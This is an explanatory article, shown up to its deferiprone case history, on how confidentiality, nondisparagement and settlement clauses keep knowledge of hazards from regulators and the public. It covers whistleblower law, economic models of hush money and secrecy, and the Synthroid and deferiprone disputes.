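# Confidentiality and nondisparagement contracts and the disclosure of hazards: finance, medicine, technology and frontier AI

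## What these contracts say and whom they silence

A speech-restricting clause is a contract term that limits what a person may say. Employers put such clauses into job contracts, staff handbooks, severance deals and lawsuit settlements, and drug companies put them into agreements with the researchers who test their products. Most have an ordinary purpose, such as stopping a departing employee from taking a firm's formula or customer list to a rival, and American courts will generally help the firm do this. But the same wording can also cover hazard information, meaning knowledge of a danger to people outside the contract, such as a drug's side effect, a battery that catches fire or a fund that cannot pay its investors. It is hard to measure how often contracts in finance, medicine and technology, and lately at the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep such knowledge from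 people who could act on it, partly because many of the contracts are themselves secret.

### The main clauses

The most common of these contracts is the nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal specified information, regardless of whether it is true or flattering. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of an NDA as a definition of what counts as confidential, the signer's duties, some exclusions, a duration and the penalties for breach. New hires often sign an NDA along with other mandatory forms, and many NDAs have no end date.

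What a nondisclosure contract covers depends mostly on how it defines confidential information, and the definition can be very wide. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Weinstein Company's definition, which covered "any confidential, private, and/or non-public information" about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. The sandwich chain Jimmy John's once claimed that its menus were confidential.

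To see how a term written for trade secrets reaches a safety defect, suppose that a maker of electric scooters has its engineers sign this invented sentence:

> Employee shall not disclose to any person outside the Company any non-public information about the Company's products, designs, tests or suppliers.

A lawyer drafts a confidentiality clause with battery chemistry in mind, but the wording covers any non-public information about products or tests. An engineer then runs a test in which one battery pack in two hundred catches fire while charging. Read literally, the clause forbids the engineer from telling a safety agency, a customer, or a friend at another firm that buys the same cells, even if nobody at the company intended to hide a fire.

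A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a person or company, even with true and public information. TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, had employees promise not to disparage the company or its investors "in any manner likely to be harmful" to them. Arnow-Richman and colleagues treat nondisparagement clauses as a particularly broad kind of NDA, but they can prohibit statements that other NDAs allow. Once a newspaper has reported the scooter fires, an NDA that covers only non-public information no longer stops the engineer from repeating the report, but a nondisparagement clause still might.

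Confidentiality clauses in settlements cover the terms of the deal and, often, the facts behind the dispute. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, protects employees of public companies who report fraud, and the Labor Department must approve settlements of their retaliation claims. For *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*, Moberly (2018) spent eight years obtaining these settlements through freedom-of-information requests and then coded 290 of them. In 81.7%, the employee promised to keep both the terms and the underlying facts confidential, and 64.1% had a nondisparagement clause. In 60.0%, the employee could disclose only what the law required, for example in answer to a subpoena. An employee who reads that wording literally may answer a regulator's subpoena but may not contact the regulator first.

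Some clauses allow employees to report but discourage them from doing so. One kind requires them to notify their employer about contacts with an agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets whistleblowers report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) anonymously, but anonymity offers little protection to someone who must also tell their employer. Only 2.1% of Moberly's agreements required notice of future disclosures, but 42.4% made employees state whether they had already filed another claim or gone to the government. Another kind of clause waives whistleblower awards. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, and in 43.8% of the agreements the employee gave up any such future award or recovery. The share was higher, at 55.9%, in agreements dated 2010 to 2013, when the new awards were being introduced, although the increase was not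 statistically significant.

These contracts can also impose financial penalties for a breach. NeuStar, a telecommunications company, had departing employees agree to forfeit all but $100 of their severance if they broke a nondisparagement clause that named the SEC. A separation agreement at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev set damages of $250,000 for breaking confidentiality. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned.

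Some agreements contain a carve-out, a sentence listing what the contract does not forbid. Moberly found that 22.4% of the settlements had a carve-out permitting reports of misconduct to the government, and 41.7% had one permitting participation in a government investigation. These percentages may not hold for ordinary job contracts, because the settlements were unusual in two ways. The signers had already complained of retaliation, which gave their employers particular reason to want silence, but the parties also knew that a federal agency would read the text.

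Researchers' contracts often contain a different term, publication rights, which sets who may publish a study's results and who may review, delay or block them. A company that pays a hospital to run a drug trial may ask to see the manuscript before it is published. This can be harmless, for example if the company wants to file a patent first, but it can also let the company suppress an unwelcome result.

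### Four audiences

Information about a hazard can go to managers inside the company, to regulators, to the public, or to peers and competitors, such as other researchers and firms facing the same danger. Each clause leaves a different set of these channels open.

| Clause | Managers | Regulators | The public | Peers and competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Usually leaves open | Blocks on paper, absent a carve-out | Blocks | Blocks |
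| Nondisparagement | Usually leaves open | Blocks if the wording reaches regulators | Blocks criticism, even if true | Blocks criticism, even if true |
| Settlement confidentiality | Usually leaves open | Often blocks volunteering, allows answers to a subpoena | Blocks | Blocks |
| Publication rights | Leaves open; the sponsor sees results early | Depends on separate reporting duties | May delay or block | May delay or block |
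| Duty to notify | No effect | Allows the report but removes anonymity | No effect | No effect |
| Award waiver | No effect | Allows the report but removes the reward | No effect | No effect |

Forfeiture has no row because it blocks nothing by itself. It raises the cost of breaking the other promises.

Contracts most reliably leave employees free to report hazards to managers, and companies even invite such reports through hotlines. However, Arnow-Richman and colleagues note that some confidentiality policies stop employees from sharing information with co-workers. Reporting to managers helps when they want to fix the problem, but otherwise disclosure depends on the other three channels.

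Peers and competitors get the least attention in law, but they may matter a good deal. In the scooter example, engineers at another firm using the same cells could be the people best placed to prevent the next fire, yet an NDA is meant to keep information from them. A carve-out for regulators helps these engineers only if the regulator passes the warning on.

### How common they are

*Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) estimates that NDAs cover about 57% of workers in the United States and that 88% of firms use them for at least some staff. These are the usual figures, and they are based on two 2017 surveys by the pay-data company Payscale.

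The worker survey drew on 33,637 people who had visited Payscale's website to learn what they could earn. The researchers weighted the answers to match the American workforce by age, sex, income and type of employer. About 57% said they had definitely or probably agreed to an NDA, and 8.5% did not know. The firm survey covered 1,855 employers, of whom 70.9% used NDAs with all their employees and another 17.3% with some, for a total of about 88%. This figure is less reliable than the one for workers because nearly half of the employers had 100 or more employees, against about 2% in the comparison census data, and the researchers did not weight the sample to correct for that. Later papers, including deHaan and colleagues', repeat the 88% as a fact about firms in general, though it describes unusually large employers.

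NDAs are most common in jobs that produce technical knowledge. In the worker survey, 72.8% of people in computer and mathematical jobs had one, compared with 64.0% in business and financial operations, 54.5% of healthcare practitioners and technicians, and 39.5% of food preparation and serving workers. A newer survey by Penn State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices, reported in Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025), put the national share at about 45%, based on nearly 2,000 respondents. Arnow-Richman and colleagues give a range of 33% to 57%. Some of that spread may come from people who are unsure what they signed, since the 57% counts "probably" as yes.

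Many workers who sign an NDA also accept other restrictions. In the Payscale data, 18% had also agreed not to join a competitor, solicit former clients or recruit former colleagues. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review article, argues that NDAs do more to deter workers from voicing concerns when combined with such restrictions. That is plausible, because losing a job over a disclosure is worse for a worker who also can't join a competitor. However, none of these surveys measured how broad the NDAs were or whether anyone had kept quiet about a danger because of one.

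### Void, but only in court

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that offends public policy. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the Supreme Court said a promise may be unenforceable when the public interest against enforcing it outweighs the interest in holding people to their bargains. An outright ban on reporting crimes to the government would clearly fail this test, but Moberly notes that employers rarely write one. They usually write general clauses like the one the scooter engineer signed, which does not mention regulators.

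The signer therefore has a defence, but usually finds out whether it works only after speaking and being sued, so even a void clause can keep people quiet. Moberly recounts *Erhart v. BofI Holding*, in which an internal auditor at BofI found conduct that he believed broke securities law. Fearing that someone would destroy the evidence, Erhart emailed confidential documents to his mother. He later sued for retaliation, and the company countersued for breach of his confidentiality agreement. In 2017 a federal court in California let him use the policy in favour of whistleblowing as a defence. It decided that this policy outweighed the company's interests because he had taken only documents directly related to the wrongdoing. An employee choosing files in a hurry cannot know which ones a judge will later consider directly related.

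The defence also depends on who receives the disclosure. Joshua Callington worked for UL, a company that audits working conditions for its customers, and was a named source for a December 2023 *New York Times* article about auditors who had missed migrant child labour. UL fired him and sued, alleging that he had taken more than 76,000 documents. *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the August 2025 ruling in the case. Judge Andrea Wood agreed that his statements concerned a matter of public interest, but held that whistleblower laws did not protect him from liability for giving confidential information to the press. The ruling treated reports to government differently. It came from a district court on an early motion, and other judges need not follow it. The firm advises companies to keep confidentiality provisions broad, make them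 outlast the job, and add an explicit exception for government agencies.

### The trade secret immunity

Congress tried to remove some of this uncertainty in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney if the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosures in sealed court filings. Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract governing confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice can still sue that worker over trade secrets, but cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or attorney fees.

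Courts have disagreed about how early in a lawsuit the immunity helps. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the first reported decision, an insurance manager had removed boxes of documents and given documents to his lawyer. The court declined to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because it did not yet know what he had taken or what he meant to do with it. It ordered him and his lawyer to hand everything over and keep no copies. The law professor Peter Menell called this a misreading in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress chose an immunity so that whistleblowers would not have to bear the cost of defending such a lawsuit.

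Michael Pircio, who worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy to the Ohio energy company FirstEnergy, fared better. He had agreed not to disclose "any Confidential Information to any person not then employed by Clearsulting". After a corruption indictment involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he downloaded files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. Both companies sued. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade secret claims at the first stage. The judge still treated immunity as a defence, one that seldom succeeds so early. It succeeded here because the companies had attached to their own complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer stating that the documents had gone only to counsel and, through counsel, to government officials. Other whistleblowers cannot count on a company's complaint including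 such evidence.

The case also exposes a gap in the statute, which gives immunity from *trade secret* claims but leaves an employer with an NDA able to sue for breach of contract. The judge barred Clearsulting's contract claim to the extent that it relied on protected disclosures, pointing out that Pircio's contract had incorporated section 1833(b). An employee whose contract lacks that language has a weaker argument. The judge dismissed the rest of the claim without prejudice, so the company could try again in state court. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist, an outside scientist or an engineer at another firm.

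### Dangers that break no law

Moberly quotes a scholarly definition of whistleblowing that includes reports of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices". Most of the law protects only reports of illegal practices. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of several kinds of fraud and of violations of SEC rules. The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud on the federal government. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede communication with the agency about possible securities violations, and the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of some law.

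For the scooter engineer this may not matter, because American consumer product law requires manufacturers to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, so hiding the fires would be illegal. If the product were too new for any safety statute to cover, the engineer would have no violation to report, even though the test result and the danger were the same. Employees in that position must also make a legal judgement before they speak, and most people who find hazards are not lawyers.

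Some statutes protect warnings about danger even when no one has broken a rule. Federal civil servants, for instance, may disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Private employees rely on a patchwork of whistleblower laws, 22 of which were enforced in 2017 by the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Someone whose hazard none of these laws covers is left with the public-policy defence, and has to ask a judge to set aside a signed promise without a statute to show that disclosure is in the public interest.

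## Economic theory: when a private promise of silence harms others

A promise of silence can benefit both signers and still do harm overall. *Illuminating Secrecy*, a legal article on confidential settlements, gives the free-market defence that defendants value silence enough to pay for it and claimants gladly take the money. But the next customer, who might have wanted to hear what the claimant knew, has no part in the deal. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a bargain a negative externality.

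In principle those people could pay the signers to talk. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) explains why this seldom happens. Workers often sign NDAs before there is bad news to sell. Many of the people who would later want the news, such as future job seekers, are absent when the parties sign. And nobody can put a price on information they don't know exists. For example, residents might outbid a factory for the news that their well water is contaminated, but only if they already suspected a problem.

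### The worker's choice

A worker who has signed one of these contracts and knows of a hazard will, on a simple economic view, speak if

> B > p × L + F

Here B is the worker's personal benefit from speaking, including a clear conscience, measured in money. The probability that the company enforces the contract is p, and L is what the worker then loses in damages and legal fees. F is the pay that the worker forfeits by speaking, such as severance or equity. F is not multiplied by p because a company can often stop paying without first winning in court. Workers decide using their own estimates of these terms, so even a void clause can keep them silent. The published version of Sockin and colleagues' paper (2026) relies on the same mechanism, in which legal risk makes workers less willing to share bad news.

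Suppose the scooter engineer from the previous section is leaving the company, which offers $40,000 in severance in return for silence about the battery fires. All figures in this example are invented. Silence saves the company $300,000 by letting it avoid a recall. The engineer values warning people at $5,000, but speaking would cost $50,000: the $40,000 severance plus $10,000 for a 10% chance of a $100,000 lawsuit. The engineer therefore signs and says nothing, which leaves the company $260,000 ahead and the engineer $35,000 ahead. The fires do $2 million of damage to scooter owners and their neighbours, which the inequality includes only to the extent that the engineer cares about it.

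| Contract or law | Benefit of speaking | Expected penalty | Forfeited pay | Does the engineer report to the safety agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract as signed | $5,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Carve-out for the agency | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Award worth $40,000 on average | $45,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Ban on forfeiture | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0 | No |
| Award and ban on forfeiture | $45,000 | $10,000 | $0 | Yes |

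The carve-out works best here because it removes both costs, though only for reports to the agency. Warning an engineer at another firm would still cost $50,000. The carve-out also works only if the departing engineer believes it. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of losing the severance anyway would face an expected loss of $8,000, which is enough to keep them silent. The carve-out must also cover every clause in the contract. *Welfare v. Consent* (2021), an economics paper on penalties for harassment, points out that a law voiding NDAs in harassment cases could leave employers free to block the same disclosures with nondisparagement clauses.

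The award in the table is based on the assumptions that the agency shares penalties with informants, as the SEC does, and that the engineer has a 20% chance of receiving $200,000. The expected award of $40,000 is slightly too small to change the engineer's decision, but a larger award would change it. If the hazard breaks no law, however, there is no penalty to share, so the engineer receives no award.

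Banning forfeiture removes most of the cost but still leaves the engineer silent. With other numbers, the ban could be the most important measure. For an employee with $1 million of equity at stake, F would be much larger than the other terms. None of these measures addresses harms outside the contract, such as gaining a reputation in the industry as a troublemaker.

### Hush money

Parties to a settlement usually know much more than a new hire does about what they are agreeing to hide, so they can put a price on keeping it secret. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models how they do so. One of its examples is a chemical leak into the groundwater near a Xerox plant in Webster, New York. Two families sued over illnesses that included a rare cancer in a teenage girl. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million without admitting liability, and the judge sealed the records and barred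 the parties from discussing the case with the press or the public. Other residents could have been ill without ever connecting their illness to the plant.

The model has a defendant, a first claimant, and possibly a second victim who does not yet know whom to blame. The defendant knows how culpable it is and whether the second victim exists, while the first claimant can only estimate both. The claimant demands one amount for an open settlement and another for a confidential one, and the defendant accepts one of the offers or goes to trial. A trial always alerts the second victim, who then sues. An open settlement is less likely to alert the second victim, and a confidential one is less likely still.

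A hypothetical example shows why a defendant would pay more for confidentiality. Suppose a second lawsuit would cost the defendant $1 million, and the second victim finds out 60% of the time after an open settlement but 10% of the time after a confidential one. A trial against the first claimant would cost a highly culpable defendant $900,000 in expected damages and legal fees and would also lead to the second lawsuit, for a total of $1.9 million. It would therefore pay up to $1.8 million for a confidential settlement, which leaves it with an expected loss of $100,000 to the second victim. If the law allowed only open settlements, it would pay at most $1.3 million, because its expected loss to the second victim would be $600,000.

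A first claimant who is confident enough to demand the maximum therefore gains $500,000 from being able to offer secrecy. The defendant's expected cost is $1.9 million either way, so the gain in effect comes from the second victim, who is less likely to be compensated.

Daughety and Reinganum found two further sources of hush money. Secrecy can avoid a trial, and the parties split the savings. Offering two prices also helps the claimant tell defendants apart and charge some of them more, so some defendants would be better off if secrecy were illegal. The option of secrecy always benefits the first claimant and harms the second. In most cases the first could compensate the second and still be better off, but the bargain doesn't require this.

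In one outcome of the model, only defendants with a second victim choose the confidential deal. A defendant who chooses it therefore reveals to the first claimant that another victim exists, but the claimant has promised not to tell anyone.

Daughety and Reinganum do not support a general ban on secret settlements. They recommend leaving the decision to judges, partly because the option of secrecy sometimes raises what defendants pay and so gives them more reason to take care. They call their findings suggestive, and their model leaves out continuing risks of harm. This is a large omission for hazards, because the second victim in the model has already been hurt and loses only compensation, whereas silence about a leaking chemical or a faulty battery can lead to more people being hurt. How often that has happened is disputed. They cite the legal scholar David Luban, who argued that sealed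 settlements hid defects in products including silicone breast implants and pickup trucks. They also cite Arthur Miller, another legal scholar, who argued that in many such cases the sealing had not caused further harm.

### When secrecy makes products less safe

*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) presents a later model of how confidential settlements affect product safety. A single firm sells to the same number of customers in each of two periods. It buys a technology without knowing how safe it is, and finds out when injured customers complain. It can then keep the technology for the second period or pay for a new one. If the firm has committed itself to openness, new customers also learn how safe the technology is. If it settles confidentially, each injured customer knows only about their own case, and only the firm knows about all the complaints. Secrecy also stops claimants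 from sharing evidence, so fewer of them can prove that the product hurt them.

The firm replaces its technology if the technology's safety, meaning the share of customers it leaves unharmed, is lower than

> average safety of a new technology − replacement cost ÷ (number of customers × loss per injury)

The firm's expected loss per injury is the sum of the harm and the cost of negotiating a settlement, multiplied by the chance that the customer can prove the case. Secrecy lowers that chance, so the firm tolerates a more dangerous product.

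Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new technology injures 5% of customers on average and that replacing the old one with it costs $480,000. There are 10,000 customers, each injury does $1,000 of harm, and each settlement costs the two sides $800 to negotiate. If three-quarters of injured customers can prove their case under openness but only a quarter can under secrecy, the average loss per injury, including negotiation costs, is $1,600 under openness and $1,200 under secrecy. An open firm then replaces any technology that injures more than 8% of customers, while a secretive firm replaces only those that injure more than 9%, so a technology that injures 8.5% stays on the market only under secrecy.

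The gap is fairly small and comes entirely from the cost of negotiating settlements. Customers who expect injuries pay less for the product, so the firm bears the cost of the harm in both cases. Daughety and Reinganum accept that when only the firm and its customers are affected, the firm makes the right replacement decision under either policy. In that setting, lower safety alone does not show that secrecy is wasteful.

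Secrecy also affects sales. A firm with a safe product charges more for it, but a firm with a dangerous product could charge the same price. In the main version of the model, customers protect themselves by buying less often at higher prices. This makes copying the price unprofitable, but the safest products lose the most sales. The average safety of products sold therefore falls even if secrecy does not weaken claimants' evidence. This measure depends on the number of units sold as well as their safety, so part of the fall comes from safe products going unsold.

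Wary customers cost firms money, so some firms would pay to prove that they are open about product injuries. The more lawsuits fail because of secrecy, the less they would pay. General Electric once made a similar commitment about prices. It promised to pass later price cuts on to earlier buyers of its turbines and hired an accounting firm to verify that it was keeping the promise. Daughety and Reinganum knew of few, if any, firms that had made such a commitment about product injuries.

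The result changes when a product can hurt bystanders, such as pedestrians hit by a car with a defective part. Bystanders can sue, but they bear some losses that are not reflected in the product's price or the firm's legal bills. The firm therefore keeps dangerous technology too long under either policy, and longer under secrecy if secrecy weakens claims. But if secrecy leaves claims as strong as before, it can make bystanders safer, because wary customers buy fewer of the dangerous products.

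A ban on secret settlements would also have to stop courts from enforcing private contracts of silence. If it only stopped judges from sealing files, parties would move the secrecy into those contracts, where judges see even less of it.

### Why good employers lose too

Sockin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the job market. They divide employers into "high-road" firms, which treat workers well, and "low-road" firms, which do not. Workers at either can praise their employer freely, but a broad NDA discourages complaints, so the firms look more alike to applicants. An earlier version of their paper, *Externalities from Silence* (2021), draws on a model by Benson and colleagues in which bad employers survive by blending in with good ones when information is scarce, and fewer can do so when there is more information. Consistent with this account, the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure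 agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the range of employers' ratings widened after three states narrowed NDAs.

deHaan and colleagues explain why a good employer often can't solve the problem by dropping its own NDA. The firm would suffer the full damage from its own bad reviews, and applicants would still doubt its promise, because it could bring the NDA back as soon as trouble arose. Good firms also have less reason to improve conditions, since applicants who know that NDAs are common infer little from an absence of complaints. A law that restricts everyone's NDAs makes the promise credible, which no firm could do alone. The same should apply to product safety. A scooter maker that pays for better batteries gains little from its clean record if buyers assume that no company's engineers are allowed to talk about fires.

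### Can outsiders read silence as bad news?

A serious objection to all of this is that outsiders can draw their own conclusions from silence. Suppose four scooter makers have zero, one, two and three fires per thousand scooters, and each can prove its rate at no cost. The maker with no fires publishes its rate. Buyers now assume that the silent makers average two fires, so the maker with one fire publishes too. The average for the remaining pair is 2.5, so the maker with two also publishes. Only the worst maker stays silent, and buyers can infer its rate. Economists call this process unravelling (a standard reference is a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom), and if it worked perfectly, an NDA would hide nothing.

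Unravelling, in which parties disclose because others would take their silence as bad news, depends on conditions that these contracts seldom meet. A company can publish a test result, but it can't easily prove that its employees know of nothing worse. Silence also has innocent causes. deHaan and colleagues expect only partial unravelling, because some workers have no interest in sharing information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when the cost of disclosure varies at random, a market can reach an equilibrium in which buyers still pay something for silent firms' products. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites studies finding that even the best sometimes stay silent. Top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

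People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders mostly withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Rare hazards give very little feedback, since someone whose scooter never catches fire learns almost nothing about what the maker withheld.

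In *Informational Externalities in Settlement Bargaining*, Daughety and Reinganum (2002) found that the first claimant sets the price of secrecy in a way that ends up hiding how culpable the defendant is. A confidential settlement therefore does not mark the defendant as one of the most culpable, as it would if only the most culpable defendants paid for secrecy.

In the main model in *Secrecy and Safety*, secrecy reduces the average safety of the products customers buy, even though they correctly infer each product's safety from its price. Suspicion also doesn't tell buyers what the hazard is. Buyers who distrust a silent scooter company may pay less, but they won't learn that the battery catches fire while charging, so they won't know to charge it outdoors. Upstairs neighbours who aren't buying a scooter can't protect themselves by paying less for one. For physical hazards, these limits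 of suspicion are probably the best answer to the unravelling argument.

### The case for confidentiality

These models leave out many of the benefits of confidentiality. A firm that cannot protect a formula has less reason to develop one, and Sockin and colleagues allow that NDAs might improve workplaces if firms share the profits from their secrets with staff. But *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* argues that other areas of law already protect the most valuable proprietary information, so courts could enforce NDAs more narrowly without putting that information at risk.

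Confidentiality may also help people inside a company be frank. Engineers who expect their memos to appear in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may order fewer tests. This is a good reason to keep early suspicions from the public and rivals, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that can hold them in confidence. However, regulators sometimes publish what they receive.

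People who report wrongdoing often need secrecy. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), a theoretical paper about accusations, notes that even a small chance of a leak exposes accusers to a risk of retaliation. It mentions Callisto, a nonprofit whose matching system makes a report official only when at least two victims name the same perpetrator. This kind of confidentiality brings more information to the authorities. Victims of harassment or medical injury may also want privacy for its own sake. A confidentiality promise that the victim can later waive provides that privacy, while one owed to the company binds victims even if they change their minds.

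In theory, secrecy also makes settlement easier. In the *Hush money* model, allowing secrecy leads to more settlements for most parameter values, which spares both sides the cost of a trial. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that California's STAND Act, which limits secrecy in harassment settlements, did not cause the dramatic harms its critics had predicted.

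Finally, some accusations are false. *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021), a Financial Times column, grants that no employer wants disgruntled former staff to criticise it unfairly, but points out that employers can already sue for defamation. A lawsuit is slow, though, and recovers little from someone with no money. A nondisparagement clause lets the company act sooner, but it forbids true criticism as well as false criticism. False accusations are also a much bigger worry when an employee posts them online than when they go to a safety agency, which can test the battery before anyone else hears the claim.

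## Case histories: hazards that contracts helped to hide

In the previous section's models, a company and someone who knows of a danger can both gain by agreeing on silence. Companies used contracts in roughly this way in the five cases below. All five became public because someone eventually spoke, sued or leaked. Because a list of known cases cannot include hazards that are still secret, these cases can show that contracts help to hide hazards, and how, but not how often. They probably also over-represent contracts that failed and people with unusual backing, such as an insurer willing to pay their lawyers.

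People also keep quiet because they fear dismissal or a lawsuit on some other ground, or because they expect nobody to believe them, so in each case the contract may not have mattered. Where those reasons would have been enough to keep people quiet, voiding the clause would change little.

### Synthroid

In 1987 Flint Laboratories wanted proof that its thyroid drug, Synthroid, was better than cheaper rivals. It paid $250,000 for a study by Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had already reported findings favourable to the drug. The contract barred the researchers from publishing without the company's permission (Sternberg, 1997, *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas*).

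Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for six weeks. (Sternberg puts the number at 24.) The differences were small and not statistically significant. In 1990 Dong sent the results to Boots, which had bought Flint. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997), Boots then disputed her methods for four years, although independent researchers appointed by the university found the study sound. In 1994 a Boots researcher published a harsh critique in a journal where he was an associate editor.

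The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) scheduled Dong's paper for January 1995. Boots, which was then selling its drug business, eventually for $1.4 billion, invoked the clause. The university's lawyers told Dong that the contract was legal and that UCSF would not defend her team if the company sued. She withdrew the paper 13 days before it was due to appear. JAMA published it in April 1997, seven years after the results came in. By then the *Wall Street Journal* had described the dispute, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put pressure on Knoll, which had taken over the drug.

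The harm to patients was mainly financial. Dong's team estimated that Americans would save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions for the hormone were generic, which comes to more than $2 billion over seven years. The true cost of the delay was probably lower, because the estimate assumes doctors would have switched immediately. Nearly four months after publication, a Knoll spokeswoman told the Daily Bruin (1997) that sales of Synthroid had not changed. Doctors now prescribe generics about six times as often as the branded versions, according to RAPS's *Good real-world outcomes for generic levothyroxine*.

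There were real scientific questions about the drugs, but these were reasons to publish a study and argue about it, and Boots could have made its case in the same journal. The gap between too little thyroid hormone and too much is narrow, and a study of 22 people can miss modest differences. After specialists' societies questioned how the FDA judged generic versions equivalent, the agency narrowed the permitted potency range from 90–110% to 95–105%.

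In this case the contract does seem to have been decisive. The journal's reviewers believed Dong, and she had submitted the paper knowing that Boots objected. She gave up only when Boots invoked the clause and the university refused to defend her. UCSF had a policy against such clauses but had allowed this one. Drummond Rennie, a JAMA editor, speculated that Boots would probably not have sued if the university had stood by her.

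### Deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri's case involved a physical danger. Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, treated people with thalassemia, an inherited anaemia. Their regular transfusions overload the body with iron, which damages major organs unless a drug removes it. The standard drug, deferoxamine, was burdensome to take, and Apotex sponsored trials of a pill called deferiprone. The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), written by a committee of inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). CAUT had intervened on Olivieri's behalf, but the committee insisted that CAUT make no public statements until the report was out.

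In 1993 Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract for a trial comparing the two drugs. The contract required all information from the trial to "remain secret and confidential" during the contract's term and for a year afterwards. The main exception was for information given to regulators to get the drug approved.

The first warning came from a different study, a long-running trial of patients who could not or would not take the standard drug. By January 1995, liver iron had settled at higher levels than expected in six of 21 patients. By August, ten patients showed signs that the trial drug was losing its effect. Apotex had meanwhile proposed dropping the yearly liver-iron tests that had raised the concern, arguing that earlier results had already shown that the drug worked.

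In early 1996 Olivieri concluded that the loss of effect was a risk to patients, and the chair of the hospital's ethics board directed her to tell them. On 24 May Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. An Apotex executive later wrote that the company "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients" because it disagreed with her assessment. An expert panel that Apotex convened agreed with the company, but two of its four members later made statements casting doubt on that conclusion.

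The threats delayed Olivieri's warnings but did not stop them. She had told patients by late July, Canada's drug regulator in August and other specialists at a conference in December. Much of the delay came from waiting for legal support from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors. It agreed to support a report to the regulator but at first would not support one to other scientists. It changed its position after the regulator would not promise to alert other countries where patients were taking the drug, which meant that telling the regulator was not enough to ensure that doctors there were warned.

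In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second danger, that deferiprone might worsen liver scarring. This time she told patients the same day she told Apotex, without waiting for her lawyers. She then withdrew several conference abstracts on her lawyers' advice, and she did not present the finding to other scientists until April.

CAUT's committee found that Apotex had no contractual basis for suppressing either finding. Both came from the long-running trial, whose contract had no confidentiality clause and replaced any earlier agreement about those patients. Olivieri's lawyers never raised this. A contract scholar also advised the committee that the clause in the comparison trial was void insofar as it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a significant risk. So the fear of a lawsuit was enough to delay her even without a valid clause. Her lawyers thought she had "significant legal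 exposure", partly because of Apotex's record of litigation.

Apotex's right to end the trials whenever it liked probably did more lasting damage than the confidentiality clause. The comparison trial was the only one in the world designed to test deferiprone against the standard drug. After Apotex ended it, the trial could no longer show how the two drugs compared, and there was no final result for anyone to leak.

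Olivieri also had reason to fear for her job. The hospital removed her as director of its programme for inherited blood disorders in January 1999, but restored her authority later that month after outside scientists and the university intervened. The university and Apotex had been discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from the company since the early 1990s, and suspended the talks only in late 1998, after the dispute became public. Thompson, Baird and Downie, in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, describe later decisions by three independent bodies and her exoneration.

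Doctors still disagree about deferiprone, a pill that removes iron from the body. The FDA first declined to approve it and licensed it years later (Olivieri, Sabouhanian and Gallie, 2019, *Single-center retrospective study*). A recent review, *Contemporary Management of Thalassemia*, says that deferiprone is effective at reducing iron, but that results may vary between patients and that it can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells.

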